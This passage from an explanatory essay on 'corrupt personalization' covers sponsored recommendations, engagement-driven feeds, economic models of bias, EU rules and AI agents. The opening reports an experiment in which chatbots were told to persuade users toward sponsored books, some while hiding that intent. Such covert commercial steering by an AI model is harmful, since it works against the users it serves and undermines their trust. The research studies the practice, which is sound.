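| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
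| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuading chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuading chatbot, with instructions to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Persuasion had a large effect, but position made little difference. The five models did not differ significantly. The sponsored books were no better on average than the others, so the persuasion must have caused the rise to 61.2 percent.

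The results weaken the case for the clear labels Sandvig wanted on paid content. The warning and labels together lowered the rate by less than six points, a difference that was not statistically significant. The results also show a weakness in the narrow definition of corrupt personalization. The labeled chatbot would not count as corrupt under that definition because it hid nothing, yet it steered people almost as well as the unlabeled one.

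It is less clear whether the participants lost anything. The researchers offered them a dollar in place of their book, and 30 to 39 percent kept the book, with no significant difference between conditions. This suggests that the persuaded readers valued their books about as much as the others did, though a single one-dollar offer is a crude measure. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in each group that had faced persuasion, and by a statistically insignificant 1.2 points in the search group. Some readers may have realized that the book was a poor choice, while others may just have resented the manipulation.

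The researchers told the chatbots to sell, so the experiment shows what such a system can do, not what any company's chatbot does. Users may have a defense. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reran earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve language models and found that a user could remove the effect with a prompt of about thirty tokens, roughly a sentence or two. The paper treats harmful sponsored products as an exception. The defense also requires a user to suspect bias, but only 22 percent of the people who talked to Salvi and colleagues' ordinary persuading chatbot reported any.

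### Engagement and learned wants

Platforms that rank by engagement assume that people's behavior reveals what they want. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports an experiment that casts doubt on this assumption. A large short-video platform wanted to reduce late-night use, so between 1 and 5 a.m. it boosted videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to bed. Late-night use rose by 14.75 percent among users who got the boost, and their overall use rose by 2.18 percent during the campaign week. The increase lasted for weeks after the boost ended.

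The researchers' explanation is that the platform had been showing some users fewer celebrity videos than they would have liked. The campaign let these users respond to such videos, and the recommender system learned from their responses and kept showing them more. The recommendations had improved in terms of engagement but become worse at serving the campaign's aim. Users' stated preferences might have settled whether this was an improvement overall, but viewing records cannot show whether people would have preferred to do something else, such as sleep.

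The same experiment shows why Sandvig's claim about learned wants is hard to test. Auditors can observe a biased ranking, but they have to infer what users want from clicks and viewing time, which also depend on what the system offers. After the campaign, the users who had received the boost watched more. They may have acquired a taste for celebrities, or their feeds may have begun to match a taste they already had. Luo and colleagues favor the second explanation, which fits their account of how the system learns, but the lasting rise in use does not by itself rule out the first.

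Much of the other work on changing preferences is theoretical. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, model a system that treats users' tastes as fixed, although its recommendations gradually shift those tastes toward whatever it shows. If the system mostly repeats what has worked before and seldom tries anything new, tastes can polarize. The paper assumes that recommendations shift tastes and derives the consequences, so its results are not evidence that the shift occurs.

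The film service, however, also offers some evidence that people partly correct for such manipulation. Viewers' extra tolerance for high prices in the prominent positions was strongest just after the trial began and then declined, which suggests that they learned not to trust those positions. Zhang and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which Godinho de Matos and others changed the number of likes displayed for films. The false likes influenced what people watched, but later viewers' own likes soon returned the films to roughly their proper places. Films may be an easy case, since viewers find out within two hours whether a recommendation was any good, while someone whose feed slowly fills with brands gets no such feedback.

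### What each design can establish

Sandvig's argument requires evidence of bias in the ranking, a loss to the user and, for his most ambitious claim, a lasting change in what the user wants. Study designs differ in how many of these they can show.

| Design | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing similar products at one time | A difference in rank that visible features do not explain | Whether the cause is bias or hidden appeal |
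| Following ranks over time | A change in how the platform treats its own products | Which ranking was better for users |
| Promoting items at random | An effect of promotion on choices, separate from quality | Loss to users, unless researchers also measure what the choices are worth to them |
| Simulating other rankings from measured demand | The size of the loss, if the model of demand is right | How people would respond to the other ranking in practice |
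| Boosting content temporarily and following users afterwards | A lasting change in behavior | Whether the users changed or only their feeds |

Researchers could test directly whether recommender systems change what people want. They could randomly assign people to different systems for several months, then give everyone the same feed and compare what the groups choose and what they say they want. Because the feed would be the same, any difference between the groups would come from changes in the users.

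## How the term has been used and what remedies were proposed

Many people now suspect that platforms rank things for their own benefit, but Sandvig's term for this, "corrupt personalization", has not become standard. Several people have used it in a slightly different sense from his.

### The phrase in other hands

On 1 July 2014, five days after the essay appeared, Felix Stalder sent the nettime mailing list a long excerpt that began just after Sandvig's Facebook examples and his formal definition of corrupt personalization, which is about where a user's attention goes. Subscribers who read only the excerpt saw the three dangers and, near the end, a description of corrupt personalization as a system that often serves a commercial interest at odds with the user's.

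The essay came out just as a row began over an experiment in which Facebook had altered the emotional tone of people's feeds to see whether their moods would change. Commentaries on the experiment by the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin and the Spanish-language blog Ornitorrinco Digital linked to Sandvig's essay, though the links are weak evidence that the commentators accepted his idea. The experiment is a poor example of corrupt personalization, because Facebook was studying its users, not steering them toward anything for sale.

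*What you don't know about Internet algorithms is hurting you*, in the Illinois Daily Herald (not the British newspaper Baker wrote about), reprints a 2015 Washington Post article that probably gave the phrase its widest audience. The writer mainly complained that Pinterest had begun to keep showing the same few foods, such as Brussels sprouts and lentil soup. This is a small example of a filter bubble. The article treated corrupt personalization as a separate and "more mercenary" problem, in which personalization "pretends to serve you" while serving a corporate motive at your expense.

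The article adds the element of pretense, which Sandvig's definition doesn't require. The addition is understandable, since Sandvig had compared the practice to a confidence game, and the literary agency for his planned book also wrote that platforms act against users "under the guise of offering help and guidance". But the difference affects the choice of remedy, because if pretense were essential, honest labels would solve the problem. Sandvig wanted labels, but he also wanted a ranking that did not depend on who had paid.

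Teachers also took up the essay. Lilly Irani commented that she had filed it to teach the following year, and it later appeared in Open Casebook's *Information Intermediaries & Algorithmic Accountability*, a chapter of a 2017 internet law casebook. The next reading in the chapter is a white paper for Google on First Amendment protection for search results. It is relevant to the essay because if the First Amendment protects a ranking as speech, an American law requiring platforms to rank results a certain way would be hard to defend.

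The essay's influence on scholarship is harder to trace because academic citations of "Sandvig et al. 2014" usually refer to his paper on audits. But Perra and Rocha used the phrase in *Modelling Opinion Dynamics in the Age of Algorithmic Personalisation* (2018) to describe what may result from friction between "societal and commercial objectives". This sets commercial objectives against society's rather than the user's, which is close to the worry about democracy that Sandvig had set aside.

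Their model is more relevant to his danger of learned wants. Each simulated user holds one of two opinions and, when active, adopts an opinion with a probability equal to its share of the posts on screen. The platform can replace a fraction z of those posts with an opinion of its choice. Suppose the other posts are a random sample and everyone updates at once. If a share p of users holds the favored opinion, the share after one round is

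p + z(1 − p)

so the opposing camp shrinks by the fraction z each time. If the platform replaces one post in twenty, the opposing camp halves in about 14 rounds. Perra and Rocha's simulations, on more realistic networks, also showed that very slight nudging can shift opinion. But they assumed that people tend to adopt the views they see, so the result is not evidence that people do.

### Sandvig's own use

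When a reader asked whether the essay was part of something longer, Sandvig joked that he needed a scholarly venue that would accept so much sarcasm. He did try to develop the idea. In *Curriculum Vita*, Sandvig (2017) listed a June 2016 conference paper, *Corrupt Personalization – Theorizing Adversarial Human-Computer Interaction*, and a book in preparation, *Corrupt Personalization*. He had signed an advance contract for the book with Yale University Press.

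Human-computer interaction is the study of how people use computers, and the word "adversarial" suggests that Sandvig was now interested more generally in software that works against its users. The agency's description of the book supports this reading, since one of its examples is flashlight apps that secretly track people and sell their location. Such apps can work against their users without personalizing any content.

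The Yale book does not seem to have appeared. Sandvig's CV from August 2024 still listed it as under contract. An older version of his lab's *Projects* page at the University of Michigan listed it as forthcoming, but a newer version lists a book called *The Feed* instead, which may be the same project under another title. A biography from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center names three of his books, from 2015, 2021 and 2026, but not the Yale book.

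Sandvig wrote the 2026 book *Auditing AI* with ten co-authors under the name Marquand House Collective, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Auditing AI* (2026). The book explains how to carry out an audit, interpret the results and act on them. HASTAC's *Auditing AI* (2026), a review from an academic network, describes two of the book's examples. One is SABRE, whose biased flight rankings resemble what Sandvig complained about in 2014. The other is Life Years from Transplant, a system for prioritizing kidney recipients, in which auditors found disparities by age, gender, geography and race. An unfair transplant list need not earn anyone money, so the book's subject is wider than corrupt personalization. Neither HASTAC nor the Berkman Klein Center mentions the phrase, which suggests that the book does not emphasize it.

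HASTAC's reviewer went further than Sandvig, concluding that chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT are designed to benefit their developers and investors, not their users. Sandvig had claimed only that the two sets of interests often differ.

### Corruption without manipulation

Without the pretense, corrupt personalization differs from manipulation. In *Online Manipulation* (2019), a leading account of manipulation, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defined it as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. On this view, the wrong lies in how the influence works, and it can be manipulation no matter who gains.

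Suppose a hotel website sorts its results by the commission each hotel pays, says so at the top of the page and offers no other order. A traveler who wants a quiet room near her sister's house has to scroll past forty hotels that pay higher commissions. The ranking is corrupt in Sandvig's sense because it draws her attention to the hotels' interests at her expense, but it isn't manipulative, since she knows how the results are sorted.

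Suppose a charity runs an app for people who have asked for help to stop smoking. Without telling users, the charity works out when they feel guiltiest about their children and sends its messages then. This is manipulation by Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's standard, but it isn't corrupt personalization, because it draws users' attention to their own interests and the charity gains nothing at their expense.

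Sponsored Stories were arguably both manipulation and corrupt personalization, which may be why the two are easy to confuse. But they call for different remedies. Openness can end manipulation because the influence is no longer hidden. It doesn't end corrupt personalization, since the traveler still has to scroll past the same forty hotels.

### Would subscriptions help?

Sandvig blamed corrupt personalization on the way platforms earn money, so an obvious remedy is a service that users pay for. Economists have found that a company running such a service can have other reasons to bias its recommendations.

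The simplest motive for biased recommendations is cost. If a streaming service pays a royalty each time someone watches another company's film, it saves money by recommending its own. Drugov and Jeon (2026), in *Dynamic Recommendation Bias*, attribute this argument to Bourreau and Gaudin, and add that a service with no films of its own would still favor films with lower royalties. But worse recommendations reduce what subscribers are willing to pay, so both companies would do better to agree on a fixed fee. Netflix licenses content for fixed fees, which removes this motive.

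Drugov and Jeon showed that a motive remains when the companies have to negotiate again. In their model, a platform offers its own content, A, and another company's content, B. Each user's taste is a number x between 0 and 1. She gets a value of v<sub>A</sub> − τx from A and v<sub>B</sub> − τ(1 − x) from B, where τ is how much taste matters. The platform knows her x, but she doesn't. Honest recommendations would send her to A if x is below

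x̂ = 1/2 + (v<sub>A</sub> − v<sub>B</sub>)/2τ

and to B otherwise. There are two periods. In each one the companies first agree on a fee, then the platform sets the subscription price, and then it makes its recommendations.

If there were only one period, bias would gain the platform nothing, since users would already have paid. With two, the first recommendations affect what users believe about their own tastes, and so what they will pay later. The platform's profit in the second period is

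α × (what users would pay for A and B) + (1 − α) × (what users would pay for A alone)

where α, between 0 and 1, is its bargaining power. A user who has heard that A suits her will pay more for a service that offers only A. The platform can then afford to let the talks fail, so it gets B more cheaply. This favors its own content. But the platform also wants users to expect a lot from the full service, which favors whichever content is better to begin with.

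The paper's formulas give the following results for a few cases:

| Users best served by the platform's own content | Platform's bargaining power (α) | Users sent to its own content |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.6 | 100% |
| 50% | 0.8 | 67% |
| 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 40% | 1 | 28% |

In the first case, the recommendation is worthless because everyone gets the same one. In the last case, the platform favors the other company's content, which is better.

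It is less clear that any of this harms users. Users in the model foresee the bias and pay less for the subscription, so on average they lose nothing, although some watch the wrong film. The companies bear the loss. The platform would be better off if it could credibly promise not to bias its recommendations, but it can't. This result depends on the platform being a monopolist that charges users the full value they get from the service. If users kept some of that value, they could lose too.

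The model is theoretical, and the mechanism may be weak in practice, but subscription services do seem to favor some content over the rest. Drugov and Jeon cite a study by Aguiar and others which found that Spotify's playlists favored music from independent labels, and they say Netflix is known for promoting its own productions. This shows that getting rid of advertisers would not be enough. It does not refute Sandvig, who blamed the "economic organization of the system" and did not say that subscriptions would fix it.

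Bias can also arise when a platform and its users have similar interests. Drugov and Jeon cite work by Calvano and others in which an algorithm with poor data overestimates how similar people are, and so recommends what suits the median consumer. A person with unusual tastes gets bad recommendations, although nobody profits from them.

YouTube is a less innocent case. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, recount how it switched from optimizing mainly for clicks to optimizing for viewing time in about 2011 and 2012. Viewers could gain from the change because optimizing for clicks had rewarded misleading titles, and YouTube could gain because longer sessions carried more advertisements. But researchers still disagree about whether long viewing shows that people value what they watch. If it does not, the platform has little reason to stop increasing viewing time when viewers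 would like it to.

### What European law requires

The European Union has gone further than Sandvig's wish list in some respects and less far in others. Article 26 of its Digital Services Act requires platforms to label advertisements clearly and name who paid for them. Article 27 requires them to explain in their terms the main criteria their recommender systems use and why some count for more than others. This resembles the 1984 rule for airline booking systems, except that the operators of those systems had to disclose the weight given to each criterion.

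Disclosure has a limited effect on people who can't act on it, as the small effect of labels in the chatbot experiment suggests. In Drugov and Jeon's model, the bias persists even though users know how large it is, because they can't check the recommendations the platform actually makes. If they could, a biased recommendation would no longer change their beliefs in the platform's favor, and the platform would have no reason to make one. A general description in the terms of service doesn't let users check recommendations, but a reliable audit might.

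The European Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was partly about such checks. It concerned X's advertising archive and researchers' access to its data, as well as its verification badges, but not how X ranked posts. In February 2026 the Commission came closer to Sandvig's subject when it told TikTok its preliminary view that the app's addictive design, including its highly personalized recommender system, broke the Act.

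Article 38 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling, the use of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make this choice easy to find on Facebook and Instagram and to stop undoing it when users reopened the apps. Meta said it would appeal.

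A feed in date order would have shown people their church's supper notice, but a ranking can be corrupt without any profiling. SABRE favored American's flights without using any information about the traveler, and a feed with no profiling can still put whoever paid at the top. When a reader suggested that good recommendations require endless data, Sandvig disagreed. He replied that, for a contest to improve its recommendations, Netflix had released data on 480,000 users, about 1 percent of the subscribers it had by 2014. He thought personalization was "squandered potential", and turning it off would also give up that potential.

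Article 6(5) of the Digital Markets Act bars the largest platforms, which the law calls gatekeepers, from self-preferencing, or ranking their own products and services above similar ones from other companies. It also requires them to rank on fair and transparent terms. In March 2025 the European Commission told Google that, in its preliminary view, Google Search broke this rule. The recent fine that Copenhagen Economics reported also concerned Google's search page.

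The rule would cover a modern SABRE, but little of what Sandvig described on Facebook. It would not apply when a brewer pays to push up a post that mentions its beer, because Facebook is not ranking its own product. It also would not cover the last row of the table, where the platform misleads users in favor of someone else's content. Even where the rule applies, users may gain little, since Farronato and colleagues found no benefit to shoppers from moving Amazon's brands down.

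### An agent of one's own

Users might not need better rankings from platforms if they had software to do the ranking for them. An AI agent, which can carry out tasks on a person's behalf, could in principle reorder a user's feed according to their instructions. This comes closer to Sandvig's "measure of goodness for me" than anything in European law. Gamba and colleagues looked at older tools promoted with similar promises (ad blockers, recommender systems, automated financial advisers and spam filters) to try to answer whether platforms would allow such agents and whose interests the agents would serve.

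The history of ad blockers is discouraging on both questions. Volunteers maintained the main list of what to block, and anyone who disagreed could copy it and start another. In 2011 the company behind Adblock Plus began to let "acceptable" advertisements through by default and to charge larger advertisers for this. People who had installed the program to keep advertisers away now had a new intermediary that advertisers paid. German courts upheld the arrangement.

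Platforms can also limit an agent without banning it. In 2019 Google announced a redesign of Chrome's extension system. Ad blockers had been able to inspect and cancel each request as a page loaded, but the new design requires them to submit a limited set of rules in advance. Google cited security and speed, and its case had some merit, since about 90 percent of the main blocking list's rules for page resources went unused in ordinary browsing. Developers disagree about how much blocking suffered. Google also sells more of the advertising that blockers target than anyone else, which is a reason not to leave the decision to Google.

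Gamba and colleagues argue that such technical choices settle political questions where few people can challenge them. Users may not notice, because the service can improve at the same time. Spam filters got much better at keeping inboxes clean while people outside the industry lost any organized way to contest what the filters blocked. Gamba and colleagues accept that better classifiers explain part of this. Many users would think the trade a good one, but it is worse for a small organization whose newsletter keeps landing in the spam folder.

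The paper describes a similar pattern forming around AI agents. Many of them connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that the AI company Anthropic released in late 2024 and later gave to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. Platform companies sit on the governing board, while organizations that represent users have no formal standing. The comparison covers only four older technologies. A shared standard could also make it easier for users to switch from an agent that serves its maker to one that serves them. Some ad blocker users could switch to Firefox, which kept the old design for extensions and where uBlock Origin, a blocker that never joined the acceptable advertisements program, still works fully.
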